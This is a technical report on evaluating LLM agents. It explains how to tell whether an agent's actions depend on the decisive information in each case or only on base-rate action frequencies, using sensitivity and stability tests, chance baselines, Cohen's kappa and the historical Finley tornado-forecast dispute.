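# Action-prior shortcuts in LLM agent evaluation: telling use of context from repetition of base rates

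## What it means for an agent to use its context

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as calling a tool, deleting a file, selling a share or restarting a server, as well as writing text. Developers usually evaluate an agent by giving it many cases and counting how often it acts correctly. In most lines of work, some actions are right far more often than others, so an agent can get many cases right by choosing actions about as often as they are usually right, regardless of the details of each case. This is an action-prior shortcut, and accuracy alone does not distinguish it from careful reading of each case.

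Agents do leave information unused. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. These percentages are rough because they rest on one model's reading of the logs, and they cover only failed runs. A run that succeeds even though the agents ignored such evidence looks like any other success, so an evaluator has to look for it deliberately.

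### Events, contexts and actions

Suppose an agent looks after a company's servers and responds to alerts from monitoring software. Each alert is an *event*, a single case on which the agent must act. For a trading agent, an event might be one news item. The *context* is everything the agent sees about the event before it acts. For the server agent, this is a serial number, the name of the server and a few lines of log. In longer tasks, the context grows as the agent works. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) represents it as the user's instruction followed by every earlier action and the resulting observation. The *action set* is the list of things the agent can do. The server agent has four actions: restart the service, escalate to an engineer, wait, or roll back the latest software update.

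A *policy* is the rule that leads from events to actions. Language models usually pick their output with some randomness, so the policy consists of probabilities, written P(action | event) and read as "the probability of the action given the event". If the agent meets the same alert ten times and restarts in nine of them, P(restart | that alert) is about 0.9. Averaging the policy over all events gives the *action prior*:

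P(action) = Σ P(event) × P(action | event), summed over all events.

These are the agent's action frequencies across all events. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, use the same sum for people and call it the marginal action probability. In this report, "action prior" means these frequencies, although the word "prior" can suggest a belief the agent held beforehand. *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (2019), a reinforcement learning paper, uses the term in the same sense and shows that the best prior that doesn't depend on the situation is the agent's actual action frequencies.

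*Decisive information* is the part of the context that determines which action is right for this event. In one alert it may be a log line reporting exhausted memory, and in another the fact that errors began two minutes after an update. *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) gives a formal counterpart, calling a shortened description "exactly action-sufficient" if choosing from it always leads to the same action as choosing from the full description. For the server agent, the log lines alone meet this definition, so the serial number can be left out.

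### Four agents and a hundred alerts

Suppose four agents receive the same 100 alerts. The right action is to restart for 60 of them, escalate for 20, wait for 15 and roll back for 5.

The *reader* works from the log lines and is always right. The *sampler* ignores the alert and picks an action at random, with probabilities of 60 per cent for restart, 20 for escalate, 15 for wait and 5 for roll back. The *constant agent* always restarts. The *identifier agent* uses only the last two digits of the serial number. It restarts on 00 to 59, escalates on 60 to 79, waits on 80 to 94 and rolls back on 95 to 99. These digits are unrelated to the fault, but over 100 consecutive alerts the rule produces exactly 60 restarts, 20 escalations, 15 waits and 5 roll-backs.

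The reader, the sampler and the identifier agent therefore have the same action prior, although the sampler's counts vary slightly on any one pass and average out over many. A chart of how often each agent takes each action would look the same for all three, even though the reader is always right and the other two use no information about the servers. The chart would distinguish only the constant agent, which is still right on 60 alerts without reading any.

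### Three distributions that are easy to confuse

"Following the base rate" can refer to three different sets of frequencies. The *target distribution* is how often each action is correct in the test set. The action prior is how often the agent takes each action over real events. The model's *no-event choices* are the actions it picks when an evaluator asks it to act without showing it an event.

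The action prior can differ greatly from the target distribution. Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, asked models to flag anomalies in system logs, using sets in which exactly half of the incidents were anomalous. Given only the instruction and the incident, Mistral-Small flagged 99.3%, 98.7% and 100% of incidents on three of the four sets, so it behaved almost like the constant agent. Its accuracy on those sets was about 50%, but its F1 score, a common measure that balances anomalies found against false alarms, was at least 0.67 and could be mistaken for modest skill if reported alone.

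An agent's overall flag rate can also match the true rate by accident. In the same benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 51.8% of all incidents, almost the true rate of 50%. The true rate was also 50% in each of the four data sets, but the model flagged 92%, 86%, 18% and 11% of incidents in them. It flagged far too many in two data sets and far too few in the other two, and these errors cancelled out in the total.

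No-event choices are harder to measure, because the evaluator has to put something where the event would go. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) describes two fillers: a token such as "N/A", and random words drawn from the test texts, with the results averaged over several draws. The filler can itself bias the answer. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that when a task paired a question with a sentence, writing "N/A" for both biased the model towards answering that they belonged together, apparently because they matched. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) lists five reference points that correction methods use for a model's built-in preference, including content-free queries, random words, an empty prompt and the average over a batch of real cases. Only the batch average is close to the action prior. A server agent might well escalate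 every blank alert and still restart on 60% of real ones, so its response to a blank alert is poor evidence of how it handles real alerts.

### Two conditions for context use

An agent uses its context if its actions are sensitive to decisive information and stable when only irrelevant details change. Let *d* be the decisive information and *r* the rest of the context. *Sensitivity* requires that if replacing *d* with *d′* makes a different action right, the agent's probability moves to that action. *Stability* requires that if *r* changes to *r′* while *d* stays the same, P(action | *d*, *r′*) equals P(action | *d*, *r*).

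Chun and Elkins (2026) tested both conditions together in *The Paradox of Robustness*. In one case, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 where the rules require 680, so the right decision is to deny. One version adds a moving story of hardship and another adds a neutral passage of about the same length, neither of which should change the decision. A further version raises the score to 700, which makes approval correct. Across eight models and nine such cases in lending, medicine and education, the hardship stories shifted approval rates by 0.1 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the evidence changed, the models made the correct new decision in 82.2% of checks, and most of the misses came from two cases about what counts as adequate documentation for a grade appeal. The second result is needed to interpret the first, because a program that denied every application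 would also show no shift in approval rates.

Applied to the alerts, the conditions separate what the action priors could not:

| Agent | Action prior (restart / escalate / wait / roll back) | Log lines change, serial number stays | Serial number changes, log lines stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 60 / 20 / 15 / 5 | Moves to the new right action | Same action |
| Sampler | 60 / 20 / 15 / 5 | Same probabilities | Same probabilities |
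| Constant agent | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | Same action | Same action |
| Identifier agent | 60 / 20 / 15 / 5 | Same action | Action may change |

The sampler and the constant agent are perfectly stable, but only because context doesn't affect them. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) test whether models name the same moral considerations after distracting text is added to a story. They acknowledge that a model giving one generic answer to every story would get a perfect score. Their data provide a partial safeguard. Similarity between answers to the clean and cluttered versions of a story averaged 0.80 to 0.86, while similarity between answers to unrelated stories averaged about 0.61. A model with a single template would have scored equally high on both.

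The identifier agent fails differently. Its action depends completely on the event, but on the wrong part of it, so anyone who knows the serial number can predict what the agent will do. The words "in the right direction" exclude a similar failure, in which an agent reacts to the log without using it, for example by switching from restart to wait when the evidence has moved from restart to roll back.

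Because outputs are sampled, an agent will often give different answers to the same alert, and an evaluator who compares single runs might mistake this variation for the effect of an edit. Repeating the unedited case shows how much the answer varies by itself. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 50 clinical dilemmas and three frontier models. On identical text, 3% of decisions departed from the model's usual choice. When the ethically loaded phrases were reworded, the figure stayed below 9%, a difference that could not be distinguished from chance. It rose sharply when the content of those phrases was reversed, so that a patient who had wanted one treatment now wanted the other. This increase shows that the decisions followed the content. It can't show that the new decisions were correct, because physicians themselves disagree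 on these dilemmas, whereas a server alert with a known remedy would allow that check.

### A claim about behaviour

Both conditions describe what an agent does when someone changes its context. Testing them requires intervention because the possible causes of an agent's action are confounded in ordinary records. If every alert that called for a roll-back came from one server, an agent that had learned to roll back whenever it saw that server's name would act the same way as one that read the log, until someone moved the fault to another server.

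These two conditions imply nothing about inner reasoning. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026), whose benchmark tests both conditions, attaches the same disclaimer to the word "causal", and research on model internals supports this caution. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model moved through a small grid with a key, a door and a goal. Simple classifiers, called probes, were trained to read the state of the game from the model's internal activity. Before the model reasoned, the probes could tell without error whether it held the key, and their best guess of its position was within one square about 95% of the time. After it reasoned, the position figure fell to 61%, yet the model's actions fitted the decoded state better than before. How much an outsider can read from a model's activity is evidently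 separate from how much the model acts on. In three failures the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) found a similar failure with an apparently different internal cause. In 100 cases from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, agents had ignored a new observation, and probing suggested that their belief was still wrong after the observation arrived. So an agent may fail because it never takes in the right information, or because it holds the information but doesn't act on it. A test of sensitivity detects both failures but can't distinguish between them.

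### When the base rate is the right answer

If a fault in the monitoring software cut every alert down to the words "service degraded", all 100 contexts would be the same, and no policy could treat the roll-back cases differently from the rest. If all mistakes were also equally bad and the agent could get no more information, restarting every time would be the best it could do, so the constant agent's behaviour would become correct without any change in the agent.

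Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* that if nothing an agent is allowed to look up differs between a world with one matching record and a world with two, it will act without asking equally often in both. In their experiments, a user asks the agent to cancel "the" flight reservation under a certain name, and two reservations fit. When the search returned only one and gave no hint of another, 36 earlier models cancelled without asking in 79% of runs, compared with 80% when there really was only one. They still did so in 54% of runs when the search returned one reservation with a count of two, and in 20% when it listed both. The newest Claude and GPT models cancelled almost every time without a hint, but never when they saw the count. The same cancellation is excusable when the search gives no hint of a second reservation, but is a failure to use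 context when the search shows a count of two.

When the context is uninformative, a guess is not always justified, because the agent may be able to fetch the missing log or ask an engineer. Jiang and colleagues call a failure *incomplete* when the agent never obtained the information it needed and *overlooked* when its action contradicted something already in the context. In 30 failed runs of GPT-5-mini in ALFWorld, they counted 8 incomplete and 20 overlooked failures. In another 30 in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, they counted 11 incomplete and 10 overlooked. The samples are small, but both kinds are clearly common. Strictly, only the overlooked failures are failures to use context.

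Information in the context can also be too weak to change which action is best. Suppose that out of 100 alerts, 60 need a restart and 5 need a roll-back, and that a disk warning appears in 6 of the restart alerts, 3 of the roll-back alerts, and no others. The warning raises the chance that a roll-back is right from 5% to 33%, but a restart is still the better choice because it is right in 6 of the 9 alerts with the warning. An agent that sees the warning and restarts has made no mistake. A fair test of sensitivity must therefore change information that changes which action is best.

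There is one more defence of the base rate, which is that reading has a cost. Lai and Gershman work out the best policy for a decision-maker who can carry only a limited amount of information from situation to action. It multiplies the action prior by a factor that grows with the value of the action in the present case:

P(action | event) ∝ P(action) × exp(β × value of the action for this event).

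The number β expresses how far the choice depends on the event. Experiments with 200 people found the predicted lean towards habitually frequent actions, and a stronger lean under time pressure. If the right action has a value of 1 and the others 0, and the prior is held at the alert frequencies for simplicity, the formula yields the sampler at β = 0 and approaches the reader as β grows. At β = 2, the agent handles 92% of the restart alerts correctly but only 28% of the roll-backs. Such an agent may be making the best use of a limited capacity, but it is more likely to miss the right action the rarer that action is, even though the log lines showing the need for a roll-back were in its context.

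## Where a model's action frequencies come from

Lai and Gershman's formula takes the action prior as given. In a language model, part of that prior exists before any event arrives. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. An action's name is a string of tokens, and the text the model learned from has already made some names more likely than others. Later training on agent tasks also shifts these probabilities, and an event changes the action only if it outweighs the combined effect of all this training.

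### Letters and names

Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement using multiple-choice exams in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*. They deleted the question from the prompt, replaced each of the four options with the word "choice", and recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer letter. Every model they tested favoured A. Position could not explain this, because they averaged over all 24 orderings of the letters.

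Moore and colleagues then tested the weakest of them, GPT-2, on MMLU, an exam of nearly 16,000 questions. It got nearly all the questions whose answer was A right and nearly all the others wrong. Its accuracy of 23.1% equals the share of questions with the answer A in the average subject, which is what the constant agent would score by always choosing A. To separate knowledge from this habit, Moore and colleagues built four versions of the exam, each with a different letter that is never the correct answer. GPT-2 scored 0.7% on the version without A and about 33% on the other three. Mistral scored 27% without A and between 45% and 51% on the others, which suggests that it could answer some questions and defaulted to A when uncertain. Llama 3's scores varied much less, from 56% to 63%.

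Changing the form of the question did not remove the problem. In a second method, the researchers put each letter into the prompt ("answer choice A is the") and compared how probable the word "best" was as the next word, so that all four options were scored on the same output token. The link between letter preference and accuracy weakened in most models, but Mistral's score on the version without A fell to 11%. The models had at most about 10 billion parameters and were given no worked examples, so these results do not describe current agents.

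A model can also work out the right answer and still output one with a higher prior probability. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to decode a word in which every letter had moved one place along the alphabet. In one case the model correctly listed the letters of "infidel" but then answered "infield". When it counted rows of identical letters, it did well on lengths such as 20 or 30 and got most other lengths wrong every time, although all lengths from 1 to 100 were equally frequent. Adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt raised accuracy considerably on some of these tasks. So did light retraining, even on answers that were not in the retraining data, which suggests that the model already had the information it needed.

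Action names usually carry more meaning than letters do. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) measured how much this meaning influences choices. They used a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem where an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, without knowing their average rewards. The three arms gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In the simplest version, the rewards never varied, so trying each arm once was enough to find the best.

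The runs differed only in the names of the arms. Some used random strings such as "f4tjo5", and others used "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". A third set used names that let a model guess an arm's value from general knowledge, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert" in a farming version. The names matched the payments in helpful runs, while the best and worst arms swapped names in misleading runs.

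The table gives results for a version in which the model recommends clothes. It reports normalised regret, which is the reward the agent missed divided by the most it could have missed. A score of 0 means always taking the best arm, and 1 means always taking the worst. UCB1 is a conventional algorithm that uses only the rewards.

| | Random strings | Rank names, helpful | Rank names, misleading | Clothing names, helpful | Clothing names, misleading |
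|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

When the arms had misleading rank names, OLMo chose "Highest" on almost every turn, received 25 each time and never discovered that "Lowest" gave 75. Starting with "Highest" was reasonable, because a name is some evidence. The context didn't include the rewards of the untried arms, so the failure is "incomplete" rather than "overlooked" in Jiang and colleagues' terms. But two more tries would have revealed those rewards. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, so the small differences in the table are unreliable, but a gap between 0 and 1 is unlikely to be due to chance.

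The rewards did influence the models, partly through their sign. When the researchers forced the first choice and set its reward between −2 and 2, Qwen3 and OLMo became much more likely to try another arm when the reward was below zero. But a negative reward can be the best available, as −25 was in the runs where the arms gave −25, −50 and −75. A warning about misleading names made the models try more arms, especially when combined with an instruction to explore. This usually lowered regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were helpful.

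Most benchmarks give their tools sensible names, so their scores reflect both what the agent learned from the task and what it guessed from the names. For example, a server agent might restart often because its restart tool is called "recommended_fix", regardless of what is in the logs.

### From the prompt straight to the action

Many agents write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they name an action, which might keep such preferences in check. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how training affects this step. They trained Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on ALFWorld's household chores, on ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, and on BFCL, a test of calling software functions.

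The researchers collected two actions for the same situation at successive stages of training. The model produced the "CoT action" after its usual reasoning. For the "prompt action", they began the model's answer with the marker that opens an action, which forced it to act at once. Both kinds of action improved together, and the gap between them stayed roughly flat, both in completed tasks and in pairwise comparisons by GPT-5.4, whose verdicts matched human ones in 93 of 100 checked cases. The gap should have widened if training mainly improved reasoning. Reasoning still helped at every stage, but much of the improvement from training was available without it.

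Liu and colleagues trace this to the length of agent prompts, which hold the instructions, the history of the task and the latest observation. When a model predicts an action token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight α, and these weights determine how much each token contributes. Training then sends a correction back to the earlier tokens. Along one of the routes it takes, the correction reaching token *i* is

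∂L/∂vᵢ = αᵢ × δ,

where L is the error on the action token, vᵢ is what token *i* contributes and δ is the correction before the model divides it up. Tokens that receive more attention therefore receive more of the correction. Nearly 80% of the attention fell on the prompt, and so did 73% to 85% of the training signal when the researchers measured it directly. These are totals, so a long prompt can dominate even if each of its tokens matters little. A comparison with exam questions, whose prompts are short, supports the explanation: there, the prompt action and the CoT action did not come to agree more often as training went on.

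In another test, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with a passage written for a different situation that led to a different action. Models at later stages of training more often kept the action that the prompt alone would have produced. Liu and colleagues reasonably interpret this as growing reliance on the prompt, but that isn't necessarily a fault. An agent that uses its context well should ignore the borrowed passage, because it doesn't match the event in the prompt.

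A change to the training gives better evidence that the shortcut is harmful. For a random 30% of examples, Liu and colleagues trained the model only on the reasoning, not on the final action. This weakens the direct link from prompt to action, which should not help if the link is sound. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for its own attempts, success on unfamiliar ALFWorld chores rose from 44% to 52% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 86% to 89% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Across the three environments and these two models, the gain averaged about 4 percentage points on unfamiliar tasks and 2 on familiar ones. The gains are modest and based on three runs per setting, but they suggest that some of the prompt cues the models had learned to use were specific to the training tasks.

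### Routines that outlast their surroundings

An agent that has learned a link of this kind may repeat a whole sequence of actions where it no longer fits. In *Align While Search*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini look for an object in a simulated home, with a different room layout and target location in every run. They pooled the actions from all runs and computed their entropy, a measure of how spread out the choices are. It was 1.94 for GPT-4o-mini and 3.11 for their own agent, which keeps an explicit estimate of where the object might be and updates it after each observation. The ratio of distinct action sequences to runs was 0.21 for GPT-4o-mini, or about one distinct sequence for every five runs, and 0.50 for their agent.

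Repeating a search order is not always a mistake, since the same order may be the best one in many homes before an agent has seen anything. A second experiment by Bae and colleagues comes closer to showing a fault. They placed an agent trained on expert searches in homes that resembled the training homes but had the objects in other places. In 84.5% of searches, it replayed a room order it had learned in training. After an agent finds a cupboard empty, its next step should depend on what it has seen, but this agent seldom departed from its training routes. More than half of its failures occurred during replays, but that is weaker evidence on its own, because replays made up most of the searches and would account for most of the failures even if they were harmless.

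A model can also have a habit of changing its action too much. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared people with four models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3, in a game for 2 to 17 players. Each player submits a number without seeing the others' numbers, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, everyone learns either that the total was too high or too low, or by exactly how much. If ten players all hear "too high by 20" and each subtracts 20, the total drops by 200, so some players have to keep their numbers unchanged.

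The share of human participants who kept one number throughout a game with exact feedback rose from 4% in small groups to 12% in medium ones and 19% in large ones. No model did so under any condition, and the models kept switching at a high rate even as the group neared the target. The models also overcorrected. For every 10 units of error, human groups moved their total by about 8 in the right direction, while model groups moved theirs by about 14.

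The models therefore used part of the context. They read the direction of the error correctly, but how often they changed their number hardly depended on how the game was going. The rest of the information helped them little. In small groups, exact feedback cut the average number of rounds people needed from 9.3 to 4.3, whereas the average for Llama 3.3, answering without written reasoning, rose from 9.0 to 11.3. Given only the direction, however, all the models finished sooner than people in small groups. Maini and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, by rewarding it for keeping its number, and it did so more often. Training can therefore change the habit, though a model rewarded for keeping its number hasn't necessarily learned when to keep it.

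### Models make poor dice

A language model would have difficulty deliberately imitating the sampler. Its software randomly samples individual tokens rather than whole actions. To match the sampler's 60/20/15/5 split, the model would have to assign exactly those probabilities to the tokens that first distinguish the actions. If it reasons beforehand, the reasoning may already have determined which action it takes.

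In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested models from the Gemini and Qwen3 families on simple versions of this task. They asked for one random value in each of 1,024 separate calls and compared the totals with the requested distribution. For the digits 0 to 9, the probability of a fair draw producing such uneven counts was below one in 10²⁰⁰. The models returned some numbers, such as 7, far too often. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3 answered 42 every time it had to pick a number from 1 to 100.

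The order of the options mattered as well as their familiarity. A model asked to choose evenly from "left, right, up, down, fire" favoured "up", but when the list began with "up, down" it favoured "left" and "right". Adjusting the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, did not fix the problem, and very high values made many answers unusable. The models' written reasoning described an even distribution correctly, so the bias did not come from confusion about what one is. *The Illusion of Randomness*, by Guo, Lv and colleagues, reports the same mismatch between stated and actual choices in rock-paper-scissors, where models state that each move should have a probability of one third but systematically depart from it.

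An opponent can exploit a model that favors some actions over others, as a game about guarding servers shows. In each round, a model defends one of four servers and an attacker strikes one of them. The defender does best by guarding each server a quarter of the time, which holds the attacker to a 75% success rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro guarded server C in 70.0% of calls and server B in 29.7%, and almost never guarded A or D. An attacker who noticed this could strike D and succeed 99.9% of the time. For the three models that Gu and colleagues report, the attacker's success rates were 96.6%, 99.9% and 99.9%.

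The models do much better when the randomness comes from an external source. Given a random number between 0 and 1, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters could choose evenly among ten digits, with no detectable bias, by dividing the interval into parts and checking where the number fell. Code that draws random numbers also worked, but only if the program started from a different seed on each call. Otherwise the models' test environment returned the same result repeatedly.

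The identifier agent divided a range of numbers in the same way, using digits from the serial number instead of a random draw. Real contexts contain many serial numbers and timestamps that a model could use like this, but Gu and colleagues did not test whether a model would do so without being told to.

Their main tests also repeat one prompt, whereas real events differ in wording. Incidental details may push a model towards restarting in one case and waiting in the next, so its totals can look well mixed even if it would always give the same answer to the same alert. But those totals won't necessarily resemble the target distribution. GPT-2 answered A almost regardless of the question, Mistral-Small flagged nearly every incident in three of Patel and colleagues' four data sets, and Gemini 3.1 Pro split its guard duty about 70 to 30 between two of four servers. An agent that ignores its events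 may behave in any of these ways, so an evaluator can't rule out an action-prior shortcut just because the agent's action frequencies are far from the correct ones.

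## What an agent can score without seeing the event

An agent that ignores its events will still get some of them right. How many depends on how often the agent takes each action and how often each action is correct. Let p(a) be the probability that the agent takes action *a*, and q(a) the share of events for which *a* is correct. If the agent's choice has nothing to do with the event, the chance that it takes *a* on an event where *a* is correct is p(a) × q(a). Adding these chances over all the actions gives

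expected accuracy = Σ p(a) × q(a).

An evaluator can use this formula to calculate the score of any *blind* policy, one that never sees the event, without running a model.

### Three baselines for the alerts

The crudest baseline picks each of the server agent's four actions a quarter of the time. Its expected accuracy is 0.25 × (0.60 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 25%. This result is the same for any target distribution, because the probabilities in brackets always add up to 1.

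The sampler is a baseline that draws actions at random with the same frequencies as the target distribution. Its expected accuracy is 0.60² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 42.5%. The constant baseline, which always restarts, scores 60%.

No blind policy can expect more than 60%. The formula is a weighted average of the q(a), with the p(a) as weights, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it:

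Σ p(a) × q(a) ≤ q_max × Σ p(a) = q_max.

Whenever the matched sampler picks an action other than restart, its chance of being right drops from 60% to 20% or less. When accuracy is the score, the sampler is therefore easier to beat than a one-line program that always restarts. An agent with 50% accuracy beats the sampler but does worse than that program.

The baselines are equal if every action is correct equally often, as in Patel and colleagues' log sets. Balancing a test set this way makes its scores easier to interpret but removes the base rates that the agent would meet in real use.

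Constant baselines can score well on agent benchmarks. In τ-bench, where agents handle simulated customer requests, some airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader accepts an empty response to them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that always returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that doing nothing satisfies only 5 of the benchmark's 115 retail tasks, or about 4%. A score of 40% would therefore be clear evidence of some ability on the retail tasks but a poor result on the airline tasks, where doing nothing scores almost as well.

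A total score below the constant baseline doesn't show that an agent ignored its events. The GPT-4o agent, for example, may have solved airline tasks that can't be solved by doing nothing, while failing some of the impossible tasks.

### Cohen's kappa

An evaluator can test whether an agent's actions are related to the events at all by comparing the agent with a sampler that has the *agent's own* action frequencies. Cohen's kappa makes this comparison. It was introduced in 1960 to measure how well two people agree when they sort the same items into categories. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, show why raw agreement is not enough. If two people each label 95% of utterances as statements and 5% as requests without listening, they will agree on 90.5% of them by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than chance.

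In a test of an agent, the answer key takes the place of one of the two people. Chance accuracy is Σ p(a) × q(a), with the agent's action prior as p. The agent's accuracy minus chance accuracy is what it achieved beyond chance, and 1 minus chance accuracy is the most it could have achieved. Kappa is the ratio of the two:

κ = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy).

Suppose an agent restarts, escalates, waits and rolls back in the same proportions as the target, and is right on 55 of the 100 alerts. Its chance accuracy is 42.5%, so κ = 0.125 / 0.575 = 0.22. This is above 0, so its actions are related to the alerts. An agent that always restarts would be right on more alerts, 60, but its κ would be 0.

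A possible breakdown of the 55 correct actions shows how both can be true. Suppose the agent restarts on 60 alerts and is right on 43 of them, while the sampler would be right on an average of 36 out of 60 restarts. On the other 40 alerts, the agent is right 12 times (8 escalations and 4 waits), but restarting would have been right 17 times. The agent has picked up some information from the alerts, but when it chooses an action other than restarting, it is more likely to lose a correct answer than to gain one.

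Whether the constant agent is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. It misses all 20 escalations, while this agent catches 8. If the evaluator calculates accuracy separately for the alerts that need each of the four actions and averages the results, this agent scores 35%, and any blind policy, including the constant one, has an expected score of 25%.

Kappa also depends on how often the agent chooses each action. Suppose another agent is also right on 55 alerts but restarts on 90, escalates on 5, waits on 3 and rolls back on 2. Its chance accuracy is 55.6%, and its kappa is about −0.01. Its 55% accuracy beats the target-matched sampler's 42.5%, which would suggest that it was using the alerts, but choosing actions at the same rates without reading them would score about as well. A report that mentions a "distribution-matched baseline" without saying whether it matches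 the targets' distribution or the agent's can mislead readers in the same way.

| Baseline | Expected accuracy on the alerts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice | 25% | Is the agent better than a random pick from the list of actions? |
| Sampler with the target's frequencies | 42.5% | Is the agent better than a random imitation of the correct frequencies? |
| Sampler with the agent's own frequencies | 42.5% and 55.6% for the two agents above | Are the agent's actions related to the events? |
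| Constant baseline | 60% | Is the agent right more often than the best fixed rule? |

A positive kappa does not show which part of the context the agent's actions are related to, because an agent that reads only the server's name can also have a positive kappa.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

Meteorologists argued over the same choice of baselines in the 1880s. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, tells the story. In the spring of 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued forecasts for 18 districts, usually twice a day, stating whether conditions favoured tornadoes. His pooled results were:

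| | Tornado occurred | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time, without studying the weather, would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley would have made 44 more correct forecasts that way.

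Finley's forecasts were still informative. A random forecaster who predicted tornadoes as often as he did would have been right about 94.7% of the time, but would have predicted only about 2 of the 51 tornadoes. Finley predicted 28. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and fewer than 1% of his other forecasts. In 1888 the mathematician M. H. Doolittle corrected Finley's percentage for chance and obtained 0.355. His formula gives the same result as Cohen's kappa, which Cohen published 72 years later. Doolittle did not claim that his measure had scientific value. He thought it was a mistake to average forecasts of a tornado with forecasts of no tornado, because the two were so different, and that removing chance from the average only made its worthlessness harder to see.

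The philosopher C. S. Peirce had proposed another measure in 1884: the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast (28 of 51) minus the share of tornado-free occasions on which he raised a false alarm (72 of 2,752). Finley's score was 0.52. A forecaster who ignores the weather, either by always saying "no tornado" or by guessing at random, is equally likely to raise the alarm whether or not a tornado occurs, and so has an expected score of 0.

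Both sides of the dispute had a point. H. H. Clayton argued in 1889 that a forecast has value only insofar as it improves on what anyone familiar with the local climate could say, which is the argument for using a constant baseline. A year later Nichols observed that the more serious an event is, the smaller the probability that justifies a warning, and a constant forecast of "no tornado" never gives a warning. Modern practice leans towards Clayton's view. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by an international working group of meteorologists, advises that random chance is usually not the best standard of comparison and suggests the long-term average or the most recent observation instead. However, a forecaster who repeats the latest observation is no longer blind and belongs with the coarse-feature baselines.

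### Testing a controller against the best fixed action

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, applied the constant baseline to agents that use tools. They trained a small model, the controller, to select the kind of step a larger model should take next: ask the user, look something up, make a reversible change, or make an irreversible one. To learn which step was best, they saved the state of ToolSandbox, a simulated environment, at 1,036 decision points. From each saved state, they ran every permitted step and let the larger model finish the task. They scored each run for success, minus penalties for cost and for unauthorised irreversible actions.

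Because every permitted step had a score, the researchers could calculate what any fixed choice would have earned. They compared 18 ways of choosing an action with the best fixed action on each of 120 test splits. Three beat it. Of the other 15, four were themselves fixed actions and one chose at random. The remaining ten were real attempts to choose between actions, and they scored lower than the best fixed action. Some of them had ended up choosing the same action every time. One method, based on how consistently the model repeats its own answer, got exactly the same average score as always looking something up.

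This baseline uses the best single action for each split, which the researchers picked after seeing the results, so it is a little stronger than any real constant policy. Always looking something up scored 0.0073 worse than the baseline. The trained controller scored 0.0092 better, while a perfect chooser would have scored 0.1107 better. The controller's advantage disappeared on 89 families of tasks it had never encountered.

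Even on familiar tasks, the advantage was weak evidence of context use. The researchers built 24 pairs of cases in which the agent lacked the same fact. In one version the fact was in the environment, so the agent should look it up, and in the other only the user knew it, so the agent should ask. The controller ranked looking things up above asking in both versions of every pair.

Full runs of the tasks also compared the controller with a schedule that intervened about as often, at 23% of decision points, but always with the same action. The controller improved the benchmark score by 0.0197 more than the schedule did (95% interval −0.0043 to 0.0437). The benefit may therefore come largely from intervening at a suitable rate rather than from choosing the right intervention for each case.

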